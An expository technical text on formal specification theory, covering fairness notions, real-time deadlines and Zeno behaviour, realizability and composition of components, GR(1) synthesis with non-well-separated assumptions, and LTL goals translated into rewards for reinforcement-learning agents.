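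The equivalence can fail for infinite systems. Let x start at 0 and at each step go up by 1 with probability 2/3 or down by 1 with probability 1/3. The designer can return x to 0 at every turn, so "infinitely often x = 0" is a large set. But x drifts upwards, so it returns to 0 infinitely often with probability 0. A designer who relies on random choice to meet such a goal needs to check the probabilities.

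### Other criteria for fairness

Apt, Francez and Katz asked for more than feasibility, the requirement that every finite run extend to a fair one. They had two further criteria for a notion of fairness:

- Equivalence robustness: if two runs differ only in the order of independent steps, either both are fair or neither is.
- Liveness enhancement: for at least one program, the notion must guarantee something that does not already follow from the program's taking steps for as long as it can.

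Lamport objects that equivalence robustness depends on how a program is written, not only on what it does. In his example, one action adds 1 to x and another adds 1 to y, both starting at 0. The proposed fairness property is that infinitely often y increases while x is greater than y. If the two actions alternate, the run satisfies this property when x increases first but not when y does. These two runs differ only by swaps of neighbouring steps, so the property is not robust. But if the designer splits each action into two, one for when x is greater than y and one for when it is not, the property becomes robust, even though the program has exactly the same behaviours.

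Lamport finds liveness enhancement no more useful. It excludes the requirement that a program keep taking steps while it can, which Apt, Francez and Katz took for granted and did not count as fairness. He sees no reason to treat this requirement differently from other fairness properties.

*Progress, Justness and Fairness* evaluates a dozen notions of fairness against three criteria from the literature and one new one. In *Justness* (2019), van Glabbeek requires any rule for deciding which paths represent complete runs to be feasible. Of Apt, Francez and Katz's three criteria, only feasibility matters to a designer who wants a machine-closed specification. The other two concern what else a notion of fairness should do, and a designer can reasonably do without them.

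Feasibility guarantees that a scheduler can satisfy a fairness condition, but a real system's scheduler may not. Van Glabbeek argues that fairness assumptions are unwarranted by default. In his example, Bart stands at a crowded bar with no queue, and at every moment the bartender could serve him but may serve someone else. Weak fairness implies that Bart eventually gets his beer, although nothing in the situation ensures it.

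Van Glabbeek prefers a weaker assumption called justness. Under justness, if a step is possible and the environment cannot block it, at least one of the components involved in that step eventually does something. For instance, if Cataline is about to eat a croissant in Paris while Alice makes endless phone calls in London, justness implies that Cataline eats it, because Alice's calls cannot stop her. It does not imply that Bart gets his beer, because serving him involves the bartender, who may be busy with other customers forever. Justness is also feasible for the process calculi that van Glabbeek considers, so assuming it there excludes no finite behaviour.

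## Deadlines and the passage of time

Even if fairness guarantees Bart his beer, it sets no limit on how long he waits. Suppose the delivery robot must answer each client request. "A reply eventually comes" is a liveness property, but if the client wants the reply within 5 minutes, a 6-minute wait violates the requirement. This kind of requirement, called bounded response, therefore looks like a safety property. In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger explains that it behaves like one because time progresses. The progress of time is itself a liveness condition, so a specification with deadlines can contain hidden prohibitions even if it has no other liveness part.

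### Why a deadline behaves like safety

Henzinger's thesis, *Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems* (1991), gives the argument in full. Each state in a behaviour now comes with the time at which an observer saw it. The thesis assumes that these times never decrease and that they eventually exceed every bound. The table evaluates "a reply comes within 5 minutes of each request" relative to the behaviours required to satisfy neither, one or both of these assumptions.

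| Assumption about time | Relative safety property? | Relative liveness property? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | yes |
| never decreases | no | no |
| never decreases and exceeds every bound | yes | no |

Without any assumption about the clock, it may jump backwards. The behaviour can then continue with a reply whose recorded time is early enough, however late it already is, so every finite sequence has a continuation that meets the deadline.

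Once time can't decrease, no continuation can satisfy the requirement if a request came at minute 0 and there is still no reply at minute 6. But the deadline is not yet a safety property, because the clock may stop. In one such behaviour, a request comes at minute 0, the clock stays at 0 forever, and no reply ever comes. This behaviour violates the requirement, yet after each of its finite prefixes the robot could still reply at minute 0.

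The second assumption rules out the stopped clock. If a behaviour violates the deadline, some request at time r has no reply by r + 5. Since time exceeds every bound, the behaviour contains an observation later than r + 5. The prefix ending at that observation already violates the deadline, and since time never decreases, no later reply can meet the deadline. The deadline is therefore a safety property relative to the two assumptions together.

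"Time never decreases" is a safety property. "Time exceeds every bound" is a liveness property, because any finite sequence can continue with the clock advancing a minute at a time. Henzinger points out that combining them lets a designer write a deadline as a liveness requirement, which is often more intuitive, and prove it with safety methods, which are often simpler.

If every step takes one unit of time, the model guarantees that time progresses, and a requirement that something happen within five steps is a safety property without further assumptions. Heim and Dimitrova use this to generate systems automatically from specifications in a fragment of LTL that expresses only safety properties, extended with time-bounded operators (*Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications*, 2023).

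### Zeno behaviour

Time can advance at every step of an infinite behaviour and still never reach a certain point. Suppose the clock reads 2.5 minutes, then 3.75, then 4.375, and each later step covers half of the remaining distance to 5. The clock never reaches minute 5. Computer scientists call this Zeno behaviour, after Zeno's paradoxes of motion.

Abadi and Lamport (1992), in *An Old-Fashioned Recipe for Real Time*, exclude both the stopped clock and the converging one with a single condition. They represent the time by a variable, *now*, and require

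NZ = for every real number t, F (now > t).

Abadi and Lamport call a safety property S nonZeno if every finite behaviour that satisfies S can be continued so that it still satisfies S and *now* grows without bound (the property NZ). Equivalently, the pair (S, NZ) is machine closed. Lamport believes that the workshop version of the paper, Abadi and Lamport (1991), introduced the terms Zeno and nonZeno and was the first to connect them with machine closure.

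A nonZeno specification may still allow Zeno behaviours. NZ rules these out without forbidding any step, just as "eventually reach the lab" rules out the robot waiting in the hall forever. A specification is Zeno only if it lets the system reach a state from which time can never pass some fixed point, and NZ then forbids whatever step led to that state.

### Time as an ordinary variable

Abadi and Lamport's recipe starts from an untimed program, S = Init ∧ G [Next], and adds *now* to it. Steps that advance *now* leave the program's variables alone, and the program's own steps take no time. Timing requirements then come in two forms, each using a timer that holds an absolute time:

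- An upper bound with timer T forbids *now* to advance past T.
- A lower bound with timer t forbids a given action while *now* is less than t.

Both are safety properties.

To require that an action A occur within δ minutes of becoming enabled, the designer sets the timer T to *now* + δ when A becomes enabled. Abadi and Lamport distinguish two kinds of timer for actions that other steps may interrupt. A volatile timer is set to infinity while A is disabled and restarts when A is enabled again. A persistent timer pauses while A is disabled, so it measures the total time A has been enabled.

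An upper bound on when an action occurs appears to enforce a deadline by stopping the clock until the action has happened. Abadi and Lamport reply that this looks absurd only to someone who reads the formula as a program that controls the clock. The formula describes a behaviour in which the action occurs before *now* passes a certain value.

These bounds guarantee progress only in combination with NZ. Suppose A has an upper bound and stays enabled forever without occurring. Its timer then keeps the same value forever, so *now* can never pass that value, which contradicts NZ. Together with NZ, an upper bound on A therefore implies weak fairness of A.

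Henzinger objects to treating time as just another part of the state, because time is continuous, never decreases and grows without bound, properties that program variables generally lack. Lamport, introducing *Real Time is Really Simple*, writes that for most purposes there is no reason to use a special real-time logic. Both approaches rely on the same assumptions about time, but Henzinger builds them into the definition of a timed behaviour, whereas Abadi and Lamport write them as formulas. The formulas make hidden prohibitions easier to find, because NZ appears in the text as a liveness condition that a reviewer can test. Henzinger's approach also needs such a test, and he supplies one by generalising machine closure to behaviours that satisfy a timing assumption.

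Some specifications need no clock. In *TLC and RealTime*, a post to the TLA+ mailing list, Lamport observes that most of today's distributed systems use timeouts only to ensure some liveness property. The designer can then model a timeout as an action that may happen at any moment. A specification needs explicit time when an action must happen within a given period.

### When the bounds leave time free to pass

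Abadi and Lamport's Theorem 1 covers programs with finitely many timing bounds, all using volatile timers. The program itself must not mention *now*, and each timer must be a separate new variable. The timed specification is then nonZeno if three conditions hold:

1. Whenever an action with an upper bound is enabled, the untimed program permits a step of that action.
2. No step belongs both to an action with an upper bound and to a different action with a lower bound.
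3. All bounds are positive, and no action has a lower bound greater than its upper bound.

The first condition resembles the one for weak and strong fairness. The second prevents the lower bound on one action from delaying another that is already due.

The paper's example of failure breaks the third condition. A queue receives messages and sends them on. Suppose it must send a message within 2 seconds of sending becoming possible, but may not send it before 3 seconds have passed. Once a message arrives and enters the queue, time can't pass the 2-second limit. Adding NZ leaves only the behaviours in which no message ever arrives. A time limit on output isn't meant to forbid input, so Abadi and Lamport treat the blocked state as an error in the specification and don't regard NZ as a repair.

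The proof finds a fairness condition that guarantees the goal, a method Lamport later applied to possibility properties. Its steps advance time by the shortest upper bound, or as far as the timers allow, and carry out any action that has come due. After an action occurs, its next deadline is at least one full bound away, so each action comes due at most once in any period shorter than the shortest bound. Only finitely many actions have deadlines, so finitely many steps carry the clock across the period, and repeating this process carries it past any given time. Weak fairness of these steps excludes no prefix, so NZ excludes none either.

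The theorem does not guarantee that an algorithm's delays are chosen correctly, as Michael Fischer's mutual exclusion protocol shows. A process waits until a shared variable x is 0, writes its own number into x within a maximum delay, waits for at least a minimum delay, and enters its critical section if x still holds its number. The proof that no two processes enter together requires the maximum delay to be shorter than the minimum. The specification is nonZeno for any positive maximum delay, because the two bounds apply to different actions. If the maximum delay is not shorter than the minimum, time can still pass, but two processes can be in the critical section at once.

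Theorem 2 extends the result to persistent timers and other cases, but not to every deadline. It does not cover, for instance, a limit on the total time a message takes to enter and leave the queue, because that limit does not bound any single action. For such requirements the designer has to prove separately that time can always progress, but can use the same method to do so.

### A self-test that blocks replies

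Suppose the delivery robot must reply within 5 minutes of each request. It handles one request at a time. It may start a self-test at any moment. The test takes exactly 8 minutes, during which the robot cannot send replies or accept new requests.

The theorem does not cover this deadline, because the 5 minutes keep running while the test disables the reply. If the designer used either of the paper's timers on the reply action, the time spent on the test would not count. If a test started immediately after a request at minute 0, the reply would then be due by minute 13, and with one test straight after another it might never come. That specification is nonZeno, but it does not require a reply within 5 minutes of the request. To express that requirement, the designer has to set the deadline to the time of the request plus 5 minutes and leave it unchanged until the reply.

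| Minute | Event | Reply due by | Test ends at | Latest time the clock can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a request arrives | 5 | – | 5, unless the robot replies |
| 0 | the robot starts a self-test | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | no reply is possible | 5 | 8 | 5 |

Each event is legal when it happens. At minute 5, however, the robot can't reply because the test is running, the test can't end before minute 8, and the clock can't advance without breaking the reply deadline. The prefix that ends with the start of the test therefore has no continuation that satisfies NZ. The same happens whenever the robot starts a test with a request outstanding, since at most 5 minutes remain and the test needs 8. With S now standing for the timed safety part,

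C(S ∧ NZ) = S ∧ "no self-test starts while a request is outstanding".

The rule comes from the requirement that time keep advancing, which seems to concern only the clock. A real clock will not stop at minute 5, so a robot built from the list of permitted steps will start the test and miss its deadline.

A model checker can find the problem if the model has finitely many states, but a clock that grows forever gives the model infinitely many. The TLA+ documentation page *How to approach modeling time?* recommends timers that count down to zero instead. If the timers count whole minutes, the robot's reply timer starts at 5 and its test timer at 8. After five ticks they read 0 and 3, and no further tick is possible.

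If the robot can do nothing else at that point, the state is a deadlock and TLC's deadlock check reports it. If the robot can still drive between the hall and the lab, there is no deadlock, although time has stopped. Abadi and Lamport note that the absence of deadlock is enough to ensure that time can always advance if every action has a minimum delay and every tick a minimum length. If there are no minimum delays, the reviewer can record ticks in the state and use a branching-time model checker to test AG EF *tick*, which holds when another tick is always reachable.

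The simplest repair is to add a guard that allows a self-test only when no request is outstanding. This moves the hidden rule into the safety part without changing the set of correct behaviours in which time progresses. The new pair is machine closed because from any reachable state the robot can finish its test, answer any outstanding request, and then let the clock run.

The other option is a longer deadline, if the client agrees to it. With an 8-minute deadline, a test that starts straight after the request ends just in time for the reply. But a test that starts at minute 1 ends at minute 9, so the longer deadline is enough by itself only if the robot never starts a test at any other time than straight after a request. Otherwise the robot still needs a guard, but a less strict one can now be used, which allows a test to start only if every outstanding request has at least 8 minutes left.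 With a 10-minute deadline, the robot can then start a test during the first 2 minutes after a request.

The choice matters more if requests can also arrive during a test. With the 5-minute deadline, a request in the first 3 minutes of a test blocks time again, even if the guard held when the robot started the test. NZ then prevents the client from sending the request, just as it prevented input to the queue. With a deadline of at least 8 minutes and the less strict guard, a request may arrive at any point in the test, because the test always ends by the time the reply is due. A designer who keeps the 5-minute deadline has to shorten the test or make it interruptible, since the robot cannot control when clients send requests.

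## Specifications in which the environment also moves

The robot's designer can forbid the robot to start a self-test but cannot forbid a client to send a request. Machine closure does not distinguish between these moves, because the continuation it requires may depend on a helpful move by the client or anyone else outside the system. When an environment makes some of the moves, the designer also needs to know whether the system can meet the goal without the environment's help.

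Suppose the building has no basement and the robot can reach the lab only by lift. In the hall the robot may wait or call the lift, and after a call the building controls whether the lift comes. If it comes, it carries the robot to the lab, where the robot's only move is back to the hall. Let S describe these moves, and let L again be "eventually reach the lab".

The pair (S, L) is machine closed, because after any number of refused calls the robot can call once more and the lift can come. But the building can also refuse every call, and then the robot never reaches the lab.

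The robot's task is much easier if the building responds at random. If the lift comes with probability 0.9 at each call, independently of earlier calls, a robot that keeps calling is still in the hall after n calls with probability 0.1ⁿ. This is 1 in 1,000 after three calls, and the robot eventually reaches the lab with probability 1. S and L are the same for both buildings, so a test for machine closure gives the same result for both.

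### Winning against any environment

In *Composing Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1993) label each step of a behaviour with the agent that took it, which separates the system's steps from the environment's. They treat a behaviour as the outcome of an infinite game. The environment chooses the initial state and moves first. At each turn it adds any finite number of steps, possibly none, and the system replies with at most one. A strategy determines the system's next step from the behaviour so far, so that step cannot depend on the future. A specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that produces a behaviour satisfying the specification, whatever the environment does.

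The lift specification is machine closed but not realizable. The original map with the basement is realizable, because the robot makes all the moves there and can go to the lab first, but it is not machine closed.

Realizability depends only on play from the start. Suppose the hall also has a ramp to the lab, and the robot has to enter a waiting bay to call the lift and cannot leave the bay until the lift comes. This specification is realizable, since the robot can take the ramp. It is also machine closed, since the lift may come. But if the robot enters the bay before its first visit to the lab, it can reach the lab only if the building sends the lift.

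The stronger condition is that, from every finite behaviour S allows, the system has a strategy for satisfying both S and L against any permitted environment. Abadi and Lamport call a pair (S, L) that meets this condition machine-realizable.

| Robot | Machine closed? | Realizable? | Strategy from every allowed prefix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| original map with basement | no | yes | no |
| lift only | yes | no | no |
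| ramp, and a bay it cannot leave until the lift comes | yes | yes | no |
| ramp, and a bay it can leave at any time | yes | yes | yes |

For the robot in the third row, the missing rule is ¬bay W lab, which has the same form as the rule about the basement. To derive such rules in general, Abadi and Lamport define the realizable part of a specification P, written R(P). It contains the behaviours that can result from a strategy that always satisfies P. They show that

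R(P) = C(R(P)) ∧ P,

so C(R(P)) can serve as the new safety part. If P is realizable, this safety part restricts only the system's steps, never the environment's.

Unlike the repair with C(S ∧ L), this one removes correct behaviours. A robot that enters the bay and is lucky with the lift satisfies S and L, but its behaviour is not in R(P) because the robot could not have guaranteed the outcome. The set of correct systems stays the same, since no system that always meets the specification enters the bay.

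Even strong fairness of a permitted action can fail this stronger test. Suppose the robot itself has to step into the lift, and the lift keeps opening its doors and closing them before the robot has a turn. Stepping in is enabled infinitely often but never happens, whatever the robot does. Abadi and Lamport's remedy is to require strong fairness of the system only if the environment never disables the action. The robot can meet this requirement by stepping in at its next turn.

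### Connecting components

Engineers often specify a component by what it guarantees under an assumption about its environment. When they connect two components, each becomes part of the other's environment, and the reasoning can become circular.

In Abadi and Lamport's example, one component guarantees that it never sends a 1 if it never receives a 2, and the other guarantees that it never sends a 2 if it never receives a 1. Once connected, neither sends its forbidden message, because whichever did so first would have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held. This argument fails if "never" is replaced with "eventually" throughout. Two components that each wait for the other's message before sending their own satisfy their separate specifications, but neither ever sends its message.

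Abadi and Lamport's rule for combining specifications requires assumptions about the environment to be safety properties. A designer who needs to assume progress can often move that assumption into the system's goal. For example, instead of assuming that the lift eventually comes and requiring the robot to eventually reach the lab, the designer can require that "if the lift eventually comes, the robot eventually reaches the lab". This does not change which systems are correct, provided that the environment can always fulfil the progress assumption whatever the system does.

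*Liveness in Timed and Untimed Systems* (Gawlick, Segala and colleagues, 1993) shows what happens when components satisfy only machine closure. It models a component as a state machine that must accept every input at any time and controls only its outputs and internal steps. A component is environment-free if, after any finite execution, it has a strategy for meeting its liveness requirement whatever inputs arrive, as long as only finitely many arrive between its turns. Environment-freedom implies machine closure.

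In one of their examples, a component must eventually produce an output. When it receives an input, it can move to a state where it can produce the output at once, or to a second state where it first needs another input. The component is machine closed, because another input may always arrive. It is also realizable, because it can choose the first state. But it is not environment-free, because it has no strategy that guarantees an output from the second state. If it is connected to a partner that sends exactly one input, it may enter the second state and never produce its output. The liveness requirement therefore rules out that move in the combined system, although it ruled out no finite behaviour of either part alone.

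Two machine-closed components can have no correct behaviour when combined. Suppose one component sends a's and the other sends b's. The first requires the combined sequence to end in "abab…" or in a's alone, and the second requires it to end in "aabbaabb…" or in b's alone, so no sequence satisfies both.

This example also shows why a strategy must not depend on the future. If the first component could place its a's according to which b's would arrive later, it could always meet its condition, and the second component could do the same. Gawlick and colleagues had considered a simpler definition that allowed such strategies, but both components satisfy it and their combination fails.

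Environment-freedom avoids these problems. Gawlick and colleagues prove that any compatible combination of environment-free components is also environment-free. Their proof combines the components' strategies so that each component keeps getting turns and meets its own liveness condition as if it were playing alone.

They also prove that an engineer can replace any of these components with a correct implementation, and the combined system will still implement the original one. This can fail if a component is not environment-free. Suppose a receiver must receive an *a* immediately followed by a *b*, and the sender may send the two letters in any order. An implementation of the sender might pick one letter at the start and send only that. This satisfies the sender's specification, but the receiver will never receive an *a* followed by a *b*.

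### Reactive safety

Because a system has to cope with everything its environment may do, a requirement with the word "eventually" can amount to a deadline. Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2011), in *Reactive Safety*, give the example of a coffee machine with two requirements:

- After someone presses the coffee button, the machine must signal a failure in the next step or eventually brew.
- After someone presses the emergency button, the machine must never brew again, starting with the next step.

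Suppose someone asks for coffee and the machine neither brews nor signals a failure in the next step. It could still brew later, so this prefix has a correct continuation. But the user may press the emergency button first, after which the machine can't meet both requirements. The ordinary closure of the two requirements rules out the user pressing the button then, which doesn't help anyone building the machine. The rule must instead restrict the machine one step earlier, when it neither brewed nor signalled a failure.

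Ehlers and Finkbeiner conclude that the machine must answer every request with an immediate failure signal. Their formulas also allow it to start brewing in the next step if nobody has pressed the emergency button, so the exact rule is that it must brew or signal a failure in the next step. Under either rule, the open-ended requirement has become a safety property.

They define reactive safety properties over whole systems, each considered with its responses to all possible inputs. A requirement is a reactive safety property if every system that violates it has some finite behaviour that no correct system could have. Every ordinary safety property is also a reactive safety property. The conjunction of the coffee machine's two requirements is a reactive safety property too, though not an ordinary one.

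The definition excludes some requirements that a finite part of a system can violate, such as "the response to input 0 differs from the response to input 1". Detecting a violation of this requirement takes a comparison of two runs. Ehlers and Finkbeiner prove that the reactive safety properties are exactly the requirements that one can check by testing each run separately against an ordinary safety property. A monitor can therefore watch a single run for violations, even if the original specification used "eventually".

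Deciding whether an LTL specification is a reactive safety property is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The problem is at least as hard as deciding realizability, which Ehlers and Finkbeiner reduce to it by adding a new output a and the requirement "infinitely often a" to the specification. If the original specification is unrealizable, no system satisfies the extended one. Every system then fails from the start, so the extended specification counts as a reactive safety property. If the original is realizable, the new requirement is a genuine liveness requirement, so the extended specification is not a reactive safety property.

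If the building can behave arbitrarily, the lift robot's goal is unrealizable, so it too counts as a reactive safety property. A reviewer therefore has to check realizability separately.

### GR(1) and the winning region

Many practical specifications avoid the cost of full LTL by using a restricted form called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. Safety rules define the moves of each side, and the rest has the form

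(G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) ⇒ (G F g₁ ∧ … ∧ G F gₙ).

If each assumption aᵢ about the environment holds infinitely often, the system must make each guarantee gⱼ hold infinitely often. Synthesis, which automatically constructs a system from such a specification, can run in time quadratic in the size of the game.

The strategic counterpart of the closure is the winning region, the set of states from which the system has a winning strategy. To find it for a goal of reaching the lab, start with the lab and repeatedly add two kinds of state:

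- a state where the robot moves and at least one of its moves leads into the set;
- a state where the building moves and all of its moves lead into the set.

The search for dead states requires only one suitable move from a state, no matter who makes it. On the lift map, that search keeps every state. But the winning region contains only states in which the robot has already reached the lab, because the building can refuse each call and send play back to the hall.

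An assumption about the building can make the region larger. Suppose that in each round the robot decides whether to call, and the building then decides whether the lift comes. Consider this GR(1) specification:

G F (the robot does not call, or the lift comes) ⇒ G F lab.

The robot wins from every state if it always calls the lift when in the hall. If the building refuses every call from some point on, the assumption fails and the robot wins. Otherwise the lift keeps coming, and the robot visits the lab infinitely often.

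A rule that keeps play inside the winning region restricts only the system. The environment's permitted moves from within the region all stay inside it, since otherwise the system could not guarantee a win. Some shields also use the region, stopping an agent from taking actions that would leave it.

### Winning by making the assumptions fail

A system can meet a specification of the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold" without doing anything useful. Suppose the lift comes only when the robot calls it, and the designer writes the building's assumption more simply, as "the lift comes infinitely often". A robot that waits in the hall and never calls the lift makes the assumption false. The implication is then true, so the robot meets its specification without ever visiting the lab.

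The same wording also counts dead ends as wins. If the basement were still on the map, a robot that went down there could never call the lift again, so the basement would belong to the winning region even though the robot could not reach the lab from it. The specification would then accept steps that the designer meant the goal to rule out, which is the opposite of a hidden prohibition.

Researchers call a specification non-well-separated if the system can avoid meeting its guarantees by preventing the environment from satisfying its assumptions. The longer assumption, "the robot does not call, or the lift comes", avoids this defect because the building can satisfy it by answering calls, whatever the robot does.

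Abadi and Lamport had already stated a condition that rules out the defect. They write that the system should win the game by making its guarantee true, not by making the environment assumption false. They therefore consider it reasonable to require that the environment has a strategy for satisfying its progress assumptions after any finite behaviour in which it has kept its safety rules. This condition is machine-realizability with the roles of system and environment exchanged.

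Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, evaluated their tools on 79 specifications and found this defect, non-well-separation, to be common. The tools distinguish several forms of it and compute strategies that force the environment to violate its assumptions. They also find a core, a minimal set of assumptions that causes the problem, so the designer knows which ones to reconsider.

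A designer can also leave the assumptions unchanged and require the synthesized system not to exploit them. Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli's *Revisiting Synthesis of GR(1) Specifications* (2010) belongs to a line of research on preventing synthesis from producing systems that violate the assumptions. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) keeps the GR(1) form and adds a condition on the system's strategy.

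In one example, a robot and a moving obstacle share a maze with two rows of three cells, and can change rows only through the middle column. The robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, on the assumption that the obstacle keeps visiting the lower left and upper right. The synthesis tool slugs produced a strategy in which the robot waits for the obstacle to move up, drives to the lower left corner, and stays there forever. The obstacle can then never return to that corner, so the assumption fails and the robot has met its specification.

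To exclude such strategies, Majumdar and colleagues require that the environment can still satisfy its assumptions after every finite behaviour the strategy allows. Let B be the set of behaviours possible under the strategy, and A the set of behaviours that satisfy the assumptions. The condition is

pre(B) = pre(B ∩ A).

This is the equation from Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper's Lemma 4.4, so it requires the assumptions to be a relative liveness property of the system's behaviours. Removing behaviours from a system can make relative liveness fail, so no requirement on individual behaviours can express the condition. Majumdar and colleagues had to change the synthesis algorithm instead.

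With one assumption and one goal, the standard algorithm accepts a state if at least one of these statements is true:

- The goal holds there, and the system can keep play in the winning region.
- The system can force play closer to the goal.
- The assumption does not hold there, and the system can either keep it from holding or get closer to the goal.

The last clause lets a robot win by blocking the obstacle forever. The new algorithm also requires that some path still lead towards the goal, even if the system cannot force play along it, and the resulting strategy always chooses moves that shorten this path. The environment can push the system back, but it can do so forever only by violating its own assumption. Under the simple wording of the lift specification, the new algorithm excludes the basement, which has no path to the lab, and makes the robot in the hall call the lift.

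The path condition alone does not guarantee that the environment can always satisfy its assumptions, because the system might be able to keep reaching all its goals forever while some assumption never holds. The algorithm's user can check for this and, if necessary, add that assumption to the list of guarantees. This does not change the meaning of the implication, since the system must meet its guarantees only when the assumptions hold.

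The number of symbolic steps grows at the same rate as in the standard method, but the strategies are larger. In a maze with 20 rows, the standard algorithm took 21 seconds to produce a strategy with 64 states, and the new one took 201 seconds to produce one with 5,799. The smaller strategy was useless because the standard algorithm's strategies blocked the obstacle in every version of this maze. When Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle jump over the robot, which made blocking impossible, the standard algorithm also produced a large strategy, with 3,926 states.

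A later paper, *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024), also synthesizes systems that do not prevent the environment from satisfying any of its assumptions, even where the specification would let them. It adds heuristics that detect the defect quickly.

Majumdar and colleagues point out that their condition assumes a flexible environment. In the maze, their robot waits in the middle of the lower row until the obstacle has reached the upper right corner. If the obstacle must first return to the lower left corner to recharge its battery, the robot is in its way. The model lets the obstacle go directly to its goal, so the strategy satisfies the condition, but the real obstacle may be stuck. A designer who knows about the battery must include it in the rules for the obstacle's moves before running the synthesis.

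## Hidden prohibitions in temporal-logic goals for reinforcement-learning agents

Synthesis starts from known rules for the moves of both sides, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning has no such rules. It tries actions, observes the results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, explain why researchers have begun to give such agents LTL goals. Designing a reward that produces the desired behaviour is difficult, whereas a task such as balancing a pole on a cart can be written simply as G up. But "eventually reach the lab" can carry the same hidden prohibitions for a learning robot as for any other, and the learning robot has no map to check for them.

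### From a formula to a reward

The usual model of the agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. The agent does not know these probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy for an LTL goal is the one most likely to satisfy it.

Standard learning algorithms need a reward that depends only on the current situation, but whether the robot has met its goal may depend on where it has been. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, describe the usual way round this:

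1. Translate the formula into a Büchi automaton.
2. Combine the automaton with the environment into a product MDP.
3. Give the agent a reward of 1 whenever the automaton visits an accepting state, and 0 otherwise. Some versions reward accepting transitions instead.

This is the product from the test for finite-state specifications, except that actions now have random outcomes. The software never has to build it. After each step, the software updates the automaton's state based on what is true in the agent's new location, and the agent chooses its next action based on both its location and the automaton's state.

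An automaton that has to guess can add a prohibition that isn't in the goal. Jackermeier and Abate use limit-deterministic automata, in which every guess is a jump from one part of the automaton to another, and the agent chooses when to jump. If the robot's goal is "from some point on, stay in the hall", it jumps when it begins its final stay. If it jumps and then leaves the hall, the product has no accepting run left, even though the robot could still meet the goal by walking back into the hall and staying there. The automaton therefore prohibits jumping before the final stay begins.

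According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), in 2014 Sadigh and colleagues first proposed using LTL goals, translated into rewards, for agents that learn without a model of their environment. In 2019 Hahn and colleagues found counterexamples to that translation and proposed one based on limit-deterministic automata. The later schemes have adjustable settings, and the policy that earns the most reward is the best one for the formula only in a limit that the settings never reach. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, objects that it is unclear how to choose the settings in practice and that the algorithms need too many samples.

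### Dead states in the formula and in the world

Hidden prohibitions appear as dead product states, which are states from which no accepting run is possible. A product state can be dead for either of two reasons.

Sometimes the agent has already violated the formula. Suppose the goal is ¬basement U lab, which requires the robot to reach the lab and stay out of the basement until then. If the robot enters the basement before reaching the lab, the automaton moves to a state from which it accepts no continuation. This state can be found by examining the automaton, without knowing anything about the building.

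In other cases the formula can still be satisfied, but not in this environment. The automaton for "eventually reach the lab" has two states, "not yet" and "visited". Neither is dead, because from "not yet" the automaton accepts every continuation that includes a visit to the lab. The pair "basement, not yet" is dead only because the basement has no way out. If the building had a lift up from the basement, the same formula would produce no dead state, so the formula alone is not enough to identify this one.

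On the robot's map, ¬basement U lab allows the same behaviours as "eventually reach the lab". The only rule it adds, that the robot must not enter the basement before reaching the lab, is already in the closure. Writing the goal this way makes the dead state visible in the automaton, where previously it arose only from the building's layout. But the designer must already know about the basement to write it.

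### The corridor and the stairs

Suppose the robot is in the hall and has two ways to the lab. A corridor takes one step and leads to the lab with probability 0.9, but drops the robot into the basement with probability 0.1. The stairs take three steps and always lead to the lab. The goal is again "eventually reach the lab".

The closure still forbids entering the basement before visiting the lab, but the robot doesn't choose whether it falls. As with the coffee machine and its emergency button, the restriction has to apply one step earlier, here to the robot's choice of route. If the robot must satisfy the goal with probability 1, it may not take the corridor before its first delivery. Afterwards it may take either route. The prohibition also depends on the stairs being open. If they were closed, no policy could satisfy the goal with probability greater than 0.9, and the corridor would be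 the best choice.

Most learning algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives after k steps by γᵏ, where γ is a number below 1. If the agent gets a single reward of 1 when it reaches the lab, the corridor is worth 0.9γ and the stairs are worth γ³.

| Discount factor γ | Value of the corridor | Value of the stairs | The learner takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | the corridor |
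| 0.949 | 0.854 | 0.854 | either |
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.970 | the stairs |

The learner's preference switches where 0.9γ = γ³, at γ = √0.9, or about 0.949. With a lower discount factor, it breaks the hidden prohibition even if it has learned every probability correctly, because the gain in discounted reward from saving two steps outweighs the one-in-ten chance of never arriving.

The loss is much greater if the robot has to visit the lab infinitely often. A robot that always takes the corridor makes nine deliveries on average and then falls into the basement, so it satisfies this goal with probability 0. Always taking the stairs satisfies it with probability 1. Suppose each delivery earns 1 and the robot needs one step to return to the hall. With γ = 0.9, the corridor is worth 2.99 and the stairs 2.12, so the learner chooses the corridor, which is certain to fail. The learner again switches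 to the stairs when γ rises above √0.9.

A discount factor closer to 1 solves the problem in this building, but not in all buildings. With γ = 0.99, a corridor that succeeds only half the time is still worth slightly more than safe stairs that take 70 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a general result by Alur and colleagues (2022) that no translation of "reach a target state" into discounted rewards guarantees that the policy with the best reward is close to the best policy for reaching the target.

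One remedy is to change what the algorithm discounts. Eventual discounting, a method that Jackermeier and Abate take from Voloshin and colleagues, discounts only at visits to accepting states, not at every step. The corridor is then worth 0.9 times as much as the stairs for any γ, so the learner takes the stairs. Jackermeier and Abate state a bound on how much probability of success this method can lose, which is proportional to the expected number of accepting visits on runs that fail. For "eventually reach the lab", a run that reaches an accepting state has already succeeded, so failing runs have no accepting visits and the method loses no probability of success.

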